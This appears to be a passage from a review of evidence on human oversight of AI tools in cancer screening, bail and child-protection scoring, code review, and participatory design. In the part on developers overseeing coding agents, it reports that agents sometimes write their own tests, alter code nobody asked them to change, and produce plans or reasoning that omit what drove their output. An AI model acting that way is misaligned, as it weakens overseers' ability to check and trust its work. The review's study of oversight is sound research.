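Sánchez describes two randomised trials of such programs. In the trial of 1,058 patients that Wang and colleagues reported in 2019, doctors found at least one adenoma in 29.1% of patients with the program and 20.3% without it. In the trial of 685 patients that Repici and colleagues reported in 2020, the rates were 54.8% and 40.4% (a ratio of 1.30, with an interval from 1.14 to 1.45).

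In the second trial, most of the additional adenomas found were smaller than a centimetre. Doctors using the program found growths of 5 millimetres or less in 33.7% of patients, compared with 26.5% for doctors without it. Many of these growths would never have become dangerous, so finding more of them does not necessarily help patients, as with the extra breast cancers. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it. The colonoscopy trials also had no measure comparable to MASAI's interval cancers, so they provide weaker evidence that patients benefited.

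### Risk scores for judges and child protection workers

A risk score about a person doesn't show the decision-maker anything they can inspect. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the cases in which a judge would receive a score called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return.

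*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports preliminary data in which the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes.

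Researchers can't easily measure whether the decisions were right, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found a way to compare decisions made with and without the score despite this. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 arrested people would commit a crime if released. Randomisation makes this number about the same in both groups. If 120 released people commit crimes in the group without the score and 110 in the group with it, the judge must have detained 80 of the 200 in the first group and 90 in the second. The improvement is 10 whether the total is 200 or 300, so researchers don't need to know the total. The method assumes that the score affects a person's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

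With this method, the study found no improvement in the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions. It also found that following the algorithm's recommendations without a judge would have been less accurate than leaving the judge to decide alone.

The second experiment had a better result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied child protection workers in the United States who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of reports, the workers could see an algorithm's estimate of the risk to the child. Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by about 30%, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction because such admissions are rare. The workers didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool freed them to focus more on the details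 of the allegation.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. A judge can read an arrested person's record herself, so the score added little to what she knew. Child protection workers have details of the allegation that the algorithm lacks, while the algorithm can summarise records that would take them hours to read. Grimon and Mills could also measure harm directly, because hospitals record a child's injury whether or not anyone investigated the family. The Dane County researchers could measure only whether the judge's decision matched what a released person would have done.

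### Features that went with benefit

None of these trials varied the task, and none compared several workflows by random assignment, so any explanation of why some succeeded is an inference. Being able to check the machine's output quickly plausibly helped, but it can't be necessary. A radiologist can look at a marked region and an endoscopist at a highlighted growth, whereas a judge can't check whether a predicted crime will happen. Child protection workers couldn't check their predictions either, yet their decisions improved.

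The explanation that fits all the cases better is that an algorithm helps more when its information or its errors differ from those of the person using it. In the German study, the program and the radiologists missed different cancers, and the child protection workers had information the algorithm lacked. In Dane County, the score was based on much the same record the judge used. This agrees with the theory that advice helps less when its evidence overlaps with what the person already knows.

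Local preparation may also have mattered. Dembrower and colleagues chose their program because it had performed best of three on scans from a Swedish hospital, then set its threshold using local images. Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that the area under the curve for a mammography program working alone could range from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. A hospital that copied MASAI's reading rule with a program at the lower end of that range would give single readings to many scans that needed two.

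The invented screening service is riskier than MASAI because nobody reads its unflagged scans. In MASAI's first analysis, not reading the scans scored 1 to 7 would have saved another 30,464 readings, about two thirds of the remainder, but would have missed six of the 244 cancers. The "AI only" arrangement in Stockholm is closer to the hospital's service, and it found almost as many cancers as two radiologists did. However, two radiologists in Stockholm discussed every scan the program flagged, while the hospital has one reader for all 1,000 of its flagged scans.

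## Observing reviewers at work with deployed systems

In ordinary practice, workers such as hospital staff decide when to use a tool, rather than being assigned to work with or without it as they would be in a trial. Researchers who observe them can often study more cases than a trial would include, and can see habits that a trial's instructions would have prevented. But the cases staff handle with the tool may differ from those they handle without it, which researchers call selection. If the difference also affects the results, it is a confounder, and its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

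### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany's breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a head radiologist. For each scan, a radiologist could use either the usual software or a viewer with an AI system. The AI system came from Vara, a Berlin company that employs some of the study's authors.

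The system labelled 57% of scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist because they looked very unlikely to show cancer. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a safety alert only if the radiologist had already judged the scan to be clear. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. She therefore searched these scans before seeing any mark, which should limit the automation bias found in laboratory experiments.

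A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its readers had used Vara's viewer.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were about the same. Without adjustment, the figures would have shown slightly more cancers found and 16% more recalls in the AI group, so the favourable conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment.

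Some radiologists read the scans labelled normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software could enlarge all four views of the breasts at once and made it easier to share annotations with colleagues who also used it. Because of this switching, 59% of scans in the AI group had the normal label, compared with 53% in the control group, and the AI group had fewer cancers to find. The researchers learned of the habit from radiologists during the study and had to change their planned analysis to account for it.

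Such a habit can hide a benefit. Suppose only unlabelled scans contain cancers, and the tool raises the number of cancers detected from 12 to 15 per 1,000 of these scans.

| Scans | Read with the tool | Cancers found | Read without it | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled normal | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Unlabelled | 4,000 | 60 | 6,000 | 72 |
| All | 12,000 | 60 | 8,000 | 72 |

The tool improves detection by a quarter wherever there is cancer to find. However, it seems to do serious harm because overall detection is 5 per 1,000 with the tool and 9 per 1,000 without it.

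Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. A statistical model estimates the probability p that a scan will be read with the tool. Each scan read with the tool counts as 1 − p of a scan, and each scan read without it counts as p. In the example, p is 0.8 for labelled scans and 0.4 for the others. In each group, the weights then add up to 1,600 for labelled scans and 2,400 for unlabelled scans. The weighted detection rates are 9.0 per 1,000 with the tool and 7.2 without it, which restores the improvement of a quarter.

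In PRAIM, p depended on which radiologists read the scan and whether it had the normal label. Weighting can't remove differences that the model leaves out. For instance, a radiologist might open an unlabelled scan, see something worrying and switch software before filing her report. The system also scored the control group's scans, so a rough check is possible. Among unlabelled scans, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group scored high enough for the alert. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancers to find among these scans, which would make the tool look better than it was.

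The researchers also ran their method on a comparison with no real intervention, where the right answer was zero. The estimated difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −10% to +12%, so this test can't rule out a bias large enough to explain much of the 17.6% gain. The randomised MASAI trial is better evidence that the gain is real. It used a different program and found 29% more cancers. In PRAIM, more than half of the additional cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a concern too.

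Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. They may have trusted the label too much, or the scans labelled normal may have been easier to read. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in scans labelled normal, but counting the ones they missed requires data on later diagnoses.

### Colonoscopies after a detection program arrived

Using a tool may also affect how well people work without it. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced a polyp detection program. The researchers examined only colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the program, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate,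 they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later colonoscopies.

The fall of 6 percentage points has an interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two periods were at different times of year, and the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Detection remained lower after a statistical adjustment, but that can correct only for differences the researchers recorded. The study had no comparison group of centres without such a program, so it can't separate the effect of introducing the program from the effects of other changes in those months.

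Even if the program was the cause, the endoscopists may have kept their skill and only searched less patiently when they knew it was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger study would follow the endoscopists for longer and compare them with others at centres without the program over the same months.

Sánchez's search, last updated in August 2026, found no other direct study of skill loss, though his review didn't aim to be exhaustive. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to test their doctors without the tool occasionally, but hospitals can't use it to predict how much skill their doctors will lose.

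### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

Since 2016, child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The model uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, and shows the result as a score from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports with the highest scores.

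For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so staff unknowingly saw some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with those the model should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. Since nobody chose which families would get a wrong score, selection is less of a problem here than in PRAIM, though the fault may have affected some kinds of family more than others.

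The study shows that staff used information beyond the displayed score, such as the caller's allegations. It doesn't show that the overrides protected children, because a wrong score in this study is one that differs from the model's intended output, and the corrected score could also be wrong about the child.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9 percentage points when staff made the decisions, and would have been 20 points with the algorithm alone.

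*An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that county officials called this research hypothetical because staff could always override the tool. The algorithm never decided alone, so the size of the gap depends on the score at which the researchers assumed it would have opened an investigation. The comparison also can't show whether the tool widened or narrowed the gap. A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since staff could have produced it by leaving Black children in danger. Comparing staff decisions with the outcome the tool predicts, removal from home, can't resolve this, because officials also decide on removals and those decisions may reflect the same biases.

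Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining concerns that Allegheny's tool, which was still in use, could discriminate against families with disabilities.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request. A colleague reviews it, and if it is acceptable, someone merges it into the code. A revert is a later change that undoes a merged one.

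*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

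Developers chose when to start using AI, and early adopters were already more productive. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. The Polish study lacked this kind of comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%, though other methods gave different figures.

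Meanwhile, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The company came to rely mostly on automated review.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

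He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate can't show whether review was working as well as before, because it is itself a result of review. Suppose 10 of every 100 pull requests contain a serious fault. Careful reviewers who reject those 10 and careless reviewers who reject 10 at random both produce a merge rate of 90%, but the careless reviewers let about nine of the faulty ones through. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents and also concluded that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

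Reverts occur after merging, so they are more informative. But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted. Reverts can also fall as a share of pull requests while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied reverts per developer by 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8, which would lower the share of reverts by about a fifth.

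The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer rose even faster, to an estimated 2.6 times its earlier level. Without records from the company's bug tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. They found no sign that developers made disproportionately many fixes after merging AI-written code, but they could match a fix to earlier work only by author and repository, not by file. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they may have missed slower damage.

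### Later fixes and the depth of review

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) traced faults more closely in popular open-source projects. They looked for fixes within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files as an earlier pull request. They then used a language model, checked against human labels, to judge whether each fix corrected that earlier change. Of the merged pull requests from AI agents, 3.7% needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of those from people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

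Agents and people may have worked on different tasks, which could explain part of the difference between them. The data end in July 2025, and agents have improved considerably since. Still, the result suggests that matching by file can reveal problems that don't show up in merge and revert rates.

Selection can also skew comparisons of how much review code receives. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no review. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had none. By their count, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests in those projects and 31% of the people's.

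That near-equality is also misleading. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments included detailed criticism but also remarks such as "thanks", so even they don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

Reviews can also become less thorough while the review rate stays the same. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, another person reviewed about 80% in both early 2024 and mid-2026. But the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its earlier level, and for pull requests with detected AI use it fell to 36%. Wordier code may explain part of the fall. More comments don't necessarily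 mean better review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than people's did, which could be because reviewers paid closer attention or because the code was more confusing.

### What to record about each review

To judge a reviewer, an organisation needs to know her first judgement, the machine's advice, her final decision and what later turned out to be true for each case. PRAIM's safety alert supplied the first three, because it appeared only after the radiologist had judged a scan to be clear. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, of which 204 led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though a second reader might have flagged some of them.

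The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, an override rate of 52%. This rate doesn't show how many of the rejections were correct. All of them were if none of those women had cancer, but if 100 did, the radiologists rejected a third of the cancers that the alerts had flagged. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of later diagnoses to estimate how many of the women had cancer.

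The hospital's test of 1,000 scans, where the model was right on 900, shows the same problem. The table compares three readers who make the same first judgements but handle disagreements with the model differently.

| | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 910 |
| Reader 2 | 70 | 15 | 55 | 860 |
| Reader 3 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 910 |

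Readers 1 and 2 override equally often, but reader 2 makes 50 more errors. Readers 1 and 3 are equally accurate, although reader 3 overrides far more often. In Allegheny, staff disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time, according to the Associated Press. That figure alone doesn't show whether their judgement was good, but the finding that they disagreed more often when the score was wrong is much better evidence that it was.

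A very low override rate is ambiguous too. A reader may never override the model because she accepts every answer without opening the scan, or because she studies each scan and reaches the same answer. The hospital could distinguish the two by asking readers to record their own judgements before seeing the model's answers. If this takes too long for every scan, the hospital could ask for it on a random sample.

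The later outcome is the hardest item to collect, because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the truth. For example, an investigation of a family may uncover neglect that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The hospital can reduce this problem by checking its decisions against a cancer registry and having another radiologist reread a random sample of scans. The sample should include scans on which the reader and the model agreed, since errors they share don't show up as disagreements.

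Sánchez proposes override rates as a safety indicator but notes that they still need validation. Even without it, they could prompt an investigation. If a reader's override rate fell from 7% to 1% within a month, the model might have improved or she might have stopped checking it, and the hospital would need the rest of the record to tell which.

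## Interviews, workshops and design with users

Records of merged code can show that reviewers left fewer comments, but researchers have to ask the reviewers why they did so and what they did instead.

The mildest form of user involvement is consultation, in which users give their views and somebody else decides what to do about them. In correction, users mark individual outputs as wrong, and developers use the marks to improve the model. Users can also be given control over settings that change how the system behaves. People can also share the decision whether to build the system at all. At the hospital, the reader could tell a workshop that 920 false alarms are too many, or mark each false alarm so that engineers can retrain the model. She could also be allowed to raise the threshold for a flag, or to vote with patients on whether to have a screening model.

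Consultation has produced detailed descriptions of people's work and wishes, but few studies have measured whether acting on them helps. Researchers have measured some effects of letting people correct and control systems. The evidence on sharing decisions about whether to build a system comes from a handful of cases.

### Developers who oversee software agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks largely on their own. The video interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All 17 used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers let the developers define oversight themselves, and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. They then labelled passages in the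 transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

Developers did much of the work before the agent wrote any code. They gave it standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. They drafted a plan with it and cut the task into small pieces that they could test separately. Few watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. Developers talked most about reviewing the results. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

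Checking was hard because the developers hadn't written the code. One who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a long time working out how the program set it. Agents also produced a lot of code, and when asked to fix one fault they sometimes changed other parts, so the developer had to review everything again. Redirecting an agent halfway through a task often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it and start over.

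Developers therefore took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the material was unfamiliar. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer had read every line, so the company would record a human review, but admitted to being no judge of the language.

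Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can check everything an agent does. But each has a weakness. A plan may leave out things the agent later does, just as a model's written reasoning can leave out the hint that changed its answer. Tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, and sometimes the agent writes the tests too. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake. The researchers didn't inspect any code, so we can't tell how many faults each shortcut let through.

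Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because confidentiality agreements made people at other firms reluctant to talk. The division of the work into stages also partly reflects the questions the researchers asked. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so someone who supervises an agent for hours at a time may work quite differently.

### Graders who became overseers

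Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with 12 people from computer science and psychology who had graded student tests. They worked in four groups of three, and each group met twice for two hours. In the first session, participants had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer, to check the points that a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had given to 82 answers. They then discussed what they had done and what would have helped. In the second session, each group designed its ideal interface on paper.

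Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the model's. They later judged this inefficient, and several reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One participant focused on answers with full marks and felt bad about only taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students the model might wrongly fail and had a better experience.

The groups wanted a clear account of their role and of the model's strengths and weaknesses. They also wanted company, and work that mattered to students. The interfaces they designed on paper had filters for borderline or extreme answers, and most showed how confident the model was. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark so that users wouldn't slip back into grading. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers, and another added a penguin that danced when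 a student did well.

Experts asked to oversee a task tend to redo it. This is the most useful finding because it showed in their behaviour as well as their opinions. If the hospital asks its reader to oversee the model without saying which scans to check, she may try to read them all.

The wish lists are weaker evidence because nobody built the interfaces or counted the errors that people caught with them. The groups asked for confidence scores and explanations, but neither helped people much in the experiments pooled by Haag and by Vaccaro and colleagues. Faas and colleagues themselves warn that a human-like assistant may increase bias. The computer science groups checked answers that o4-mini had both written and graded, and it may make different marking errors on real students' work.

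### What a small sample can establish

Interviews are good for discovering common practices. If one developer in five used a certain shortcut, a random sample of 17 would have only a 2% chance (0.8¹⁷) of including nobody who used it. If one in fifty used it, that chance would be 71%.

Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a practice is. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 people and name five who relied on the agent's plan. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share from about 10% to 56%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers started with professional contacts and asked them to suggest others.

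People can also describe only what they notice and are willing to admit. A developer may say that she skims summaries, but she can't report the faults she overlooked. Workshops have the same limit, though watching people do a task helps. To find out whether people catch more grading errors when an interface has no accept button, researchers would need to plant errors and randomly assign people to a version with or without the button.

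### Correction at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) keeps a database of about 7 million current shares, bonds and funds, which central banks use for statistics and policy. Fixed rules flag doubtful records, and data staff at the national central banks confirm or correct them. Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops*, used more than a million past changes to train a model that predicts whether a member of staff would correct a record. The model then ranks the records by

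priority = probability of an error × value of the security.

A 10% chance of an error in a bond worth 5 billion euros therefore comes before a 90% chance in one worth 100 million.

When the model flags a record, Shapley values divide the credit for the prediction among the record's inputs, showing which ones made it look suspicious. A member of staff investigates and either confirms or corrects the record, and the decision becomes a training example for the next version of the model. When someone who uses the data finds an error that the model did not flag, the staff report it to the team that runs the database. The team looks at the Shapley values and at similar records in the training data to find out why the model classified the record as normal.

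The researchers tested the model on the most recent fifth of the changes. In the table, precision is the share of flagged records that staff had changed, and recall is the share of changed records that the model flagged. The last two columns cover only changes staff made in the tool where the model was meant to run.

| Item | Precision, all changes | Recall, all changes | Precision, changes in the tool | Recall, changes in the tool |
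|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount outstanding | 41% | 76% | 50% | 23% |
| Coupon date | 6% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Security status | 46% | 80% | 46% | 75% |
| Maturity date | 41% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Issue date | 96% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Dividend amount | 37% | 55% | 50% | 62% |
| Statistical classification | 74% | over 99% | 25% | 37% |

The model failed completely on three kinds of date. Most of its training examples came from another tool, which staff use to correct many records at once, and the errors they fix that way differ from the ones they examine individually. This is a distribution shift, even though the same staff made both sets of corrections to the same database.

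The researchers also scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the real errors come first. For coupon dates, the first ten records scored 0.97 even though the model had flagged none, because a ranking needs no cutoff. For dividends, even the first 1,000 records scored 0, although the model had flagged 62% of the errors. The errors may have been in small securities, which the formula moves down the list.

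All of these measurements used past data. Mougan and colleagues expected the system to save staff time or improve the data, and eventually to increase trust, but they measured none of these effects and hadn't yet put the full system into use. A model that learns from corrections may also learn to overlook the same errors as the staff, because errors that nobody noticed, like the hospital's 20 missed cancers, stay in the records as correct values.

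A second ECB system did lead to changes in practice. Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021), in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, describe a program that searches banks' reports to their supervisors for numerical patterns. Experts studied the patterns and wrote new checks, which went into use. They also asked banks about a few suspicious values, and some turned out to be misreported. But the paper gives no figures for either benefit and doesn't compare these experts with others who hadn't seen the patterns.

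*Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues in which giving a model feedback could lower people's trust in it and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the model improved. Users could therefore trust a system less even as it becomes more trustworthy. Perhaps giving feedback lowers trust because people who look for errors remember them.

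### Forecasts that people can adjust

Giving people some control over an algorithm seems to increase their trust in it. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer a human forecaster, even if they have also seen the algorithm do better. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether a little control would change this preference. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, for a bonus of up to $5. They could use a statistical model, but learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

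One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. If they chose the model, a second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. In the second experiment, the size of the permitted change made little difference. In the third, people who could make changes were more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

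Greater use of the model came with better predictions here because the model was more accurate than the people. People's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. Suppose people alone are off by 22 percentiles, the unchanged model by 17.5 and the adjusted model by 19. If 30% of people accept a model they can't change and the rest predict alone, the average error is 20.7. If 70% accept a model they can adjust, it is 19.9. Adjusting the model adds error, but less than ignoring it does. If everyone used the model unchanged, the average error would fall to 17.5.

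If a model forecasts worse than its users, the same freedom could lead more people to rely on bad forecasts. It can also raise users' opinion of a model that has not improved. If the hospital let its reader move the threshold for a flag and she became more willing to use the model, the hospital would still have to count the cancers found to learn whether patients benefited.

### Voting on who receives donated food

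In Pittsburgh, a charity called 412 Food Rescue matches donated food with organisations that can distribute it, and volunteers drive it there. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving but may leave out neighbourhoods with greater need. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working on this choice with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff.

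Each participant built a small model of how they would allocate donations. For every new donation, these models rank the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives each recipient points based on its position in each ranking. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes an earlier stage of the project, there were hundreds of possible recipients and a few dozen voters.

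With three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. Suppose three voters' models rank the recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins although most voters prefer A, because nobody ranks B last. The system then shows its recommendation, with an explanation, to the staff member who makes the decision.

In a test on past donations, the resulting algorithm distributed food more equitably than the charity's human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants considered it fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions.

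Lee and colleagues turned people's views into a working rule and measured what it would do, which is better evidence than a list of what people want. But a test on past data can't show whether volunteers would accept the longer drives or whether the food would reach hungrier people. The study also compared the algorithm with human dispatchers, not with an algorithm designed by experts alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from participation. And people who helped to build a rule may consider it fairer than people who are only affected by it.

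### Approval without power

Critics object that an organisation can use participation to make a system look legitimate while keeping every decision to itself. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about the Allegheny child protection tool, which mention early meetings with "key external stakeholders". The documents list officials, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. They don't list families whom the tool would score, though advocacy groups may have spoken for some of them. Researchers interviewed affected families in 2019, but the official documents don't mention what those families said, even as something the county considered and rejected. The tool had been in use for three years by then, so these interviews couldn't have shaped its first version, but the county could have asked families itself.

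Consultation through representatives is common. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), city staff mapped a municipal system with ombudsmen and civil society groups, whom the researchers chose for their role in protecting citizens. Such representatives know the law and see many complaints, but they aren't subject to the decisions themselves. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of repeated consultations that change nothing. People who stay away may also have the strongest objections, and *Power to the People?* (2022) treats abstaining as a possible form of participation.

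People can contribute a lot to an AI system without gaining any control over it. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), many people supplied components, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems centrally, and they state that they did not implement collective governance.

The best reply to the critics is to cite decisions that participants changed. In the Pittsburgh project, participants' models determined the algorithm's recommendations. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for dividing a public budget in which citizens vote on the algorithm's settings before it runs, including how much of the money should be allocated by individual votes. In both cases, though, the designers chose the method and decided what participants could vote on, and nobody voted on whether to use an algorithm.

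People affected by a system have sometimes stopped it, but usually from outside the design process. Lee and colleagues recount that Boston dropped software for scheduling school start times after the community objected. Its designers had tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to families. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam also objected to a model their city was developing. Boston's families had power because they could make the plan too unpopular to carry out. Taking part in a workshop doesn't give people that power. If the hospital wants its patients to share the decision, it has to ask them before it buys the model, and agree beforehand on what would make it decide not to buy it.

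## Audits, legal duties and investigations of failures

Patients who had no say in whether the hospital bought its screening model can still demand an account of how the screening service treated them. A useful account requires a record of how the service made its decisions, someone with the right to examine that record, a standard for judging the decisions, and consequences for the people responsible if the decisions fall short of it.

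Different examiners need different records. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) follows Bovens in listing elected representatives, courts, regulators and auditors, professional peers, and the public as examiners. A court deciding on compensation needs to know what happened to one patient, while a regulator needs the error rates for all patients.

### Records from purchase to complaint

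Much of the research on accountable algorithms tries to make models explainable. Cobbe and colleagues consider this too narrow, because the fault often lies in what people did around the model. They draw instead on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Judges who review such a decision look mostly at how the official made it, rather than whether it was right. They check that the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, avoided any appearance of bias, and didn't simply hand the decision to someone else.

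A reviewer can check much of this without understanding the model's calculations. To find out whether a lender's model used irrelevant information, she can look at the inputs the developers chose, the training data and the data entered for this applicant. The framework divides the life of a system into four stages and sets out what to record at each. The right-hand column shows how it applies to the screening service.

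| Stage | Steps | What the hospital could record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why it chose this target, who approved the limit of 1,000 flags, what the supplier must disclose |
| Model building | Data collection, preparation, training, testing | Where the scans and labels came from, which versions the developers rejected, errors by patient group |
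| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The model version, score and threshold for each scan, what the reader saw and decided, who was called back |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the service, what they found, what changed, what the hospital told patients |

Suppose a patient complains that the model missed her cancer. The log shows that her scan scored just below the threshold, and the commissioning records show that managers chose that threshold because the hospital could afford to have only 1,000 scans read. They already knew from tests that about 20 cancers would be missed as a result. An explanation of the model's output would have pointed to pixels in her scan, but not to the staffing decision that left the scan unread.

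Cobbe and colleagues insist that organisations must record what staff actually do, because this often differs from the written procedure. If the procedure requires the reader to examine every flagged scan, a log of how long she had each one open is better evidence of what she did than the procedure is. Organisations also need to secure access to some records before anything goes wrong. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because another company owned the system and its workings were protected as intellectual property. A hospital can avoid this problem by including a duty to disclose in its contract with the supplier.

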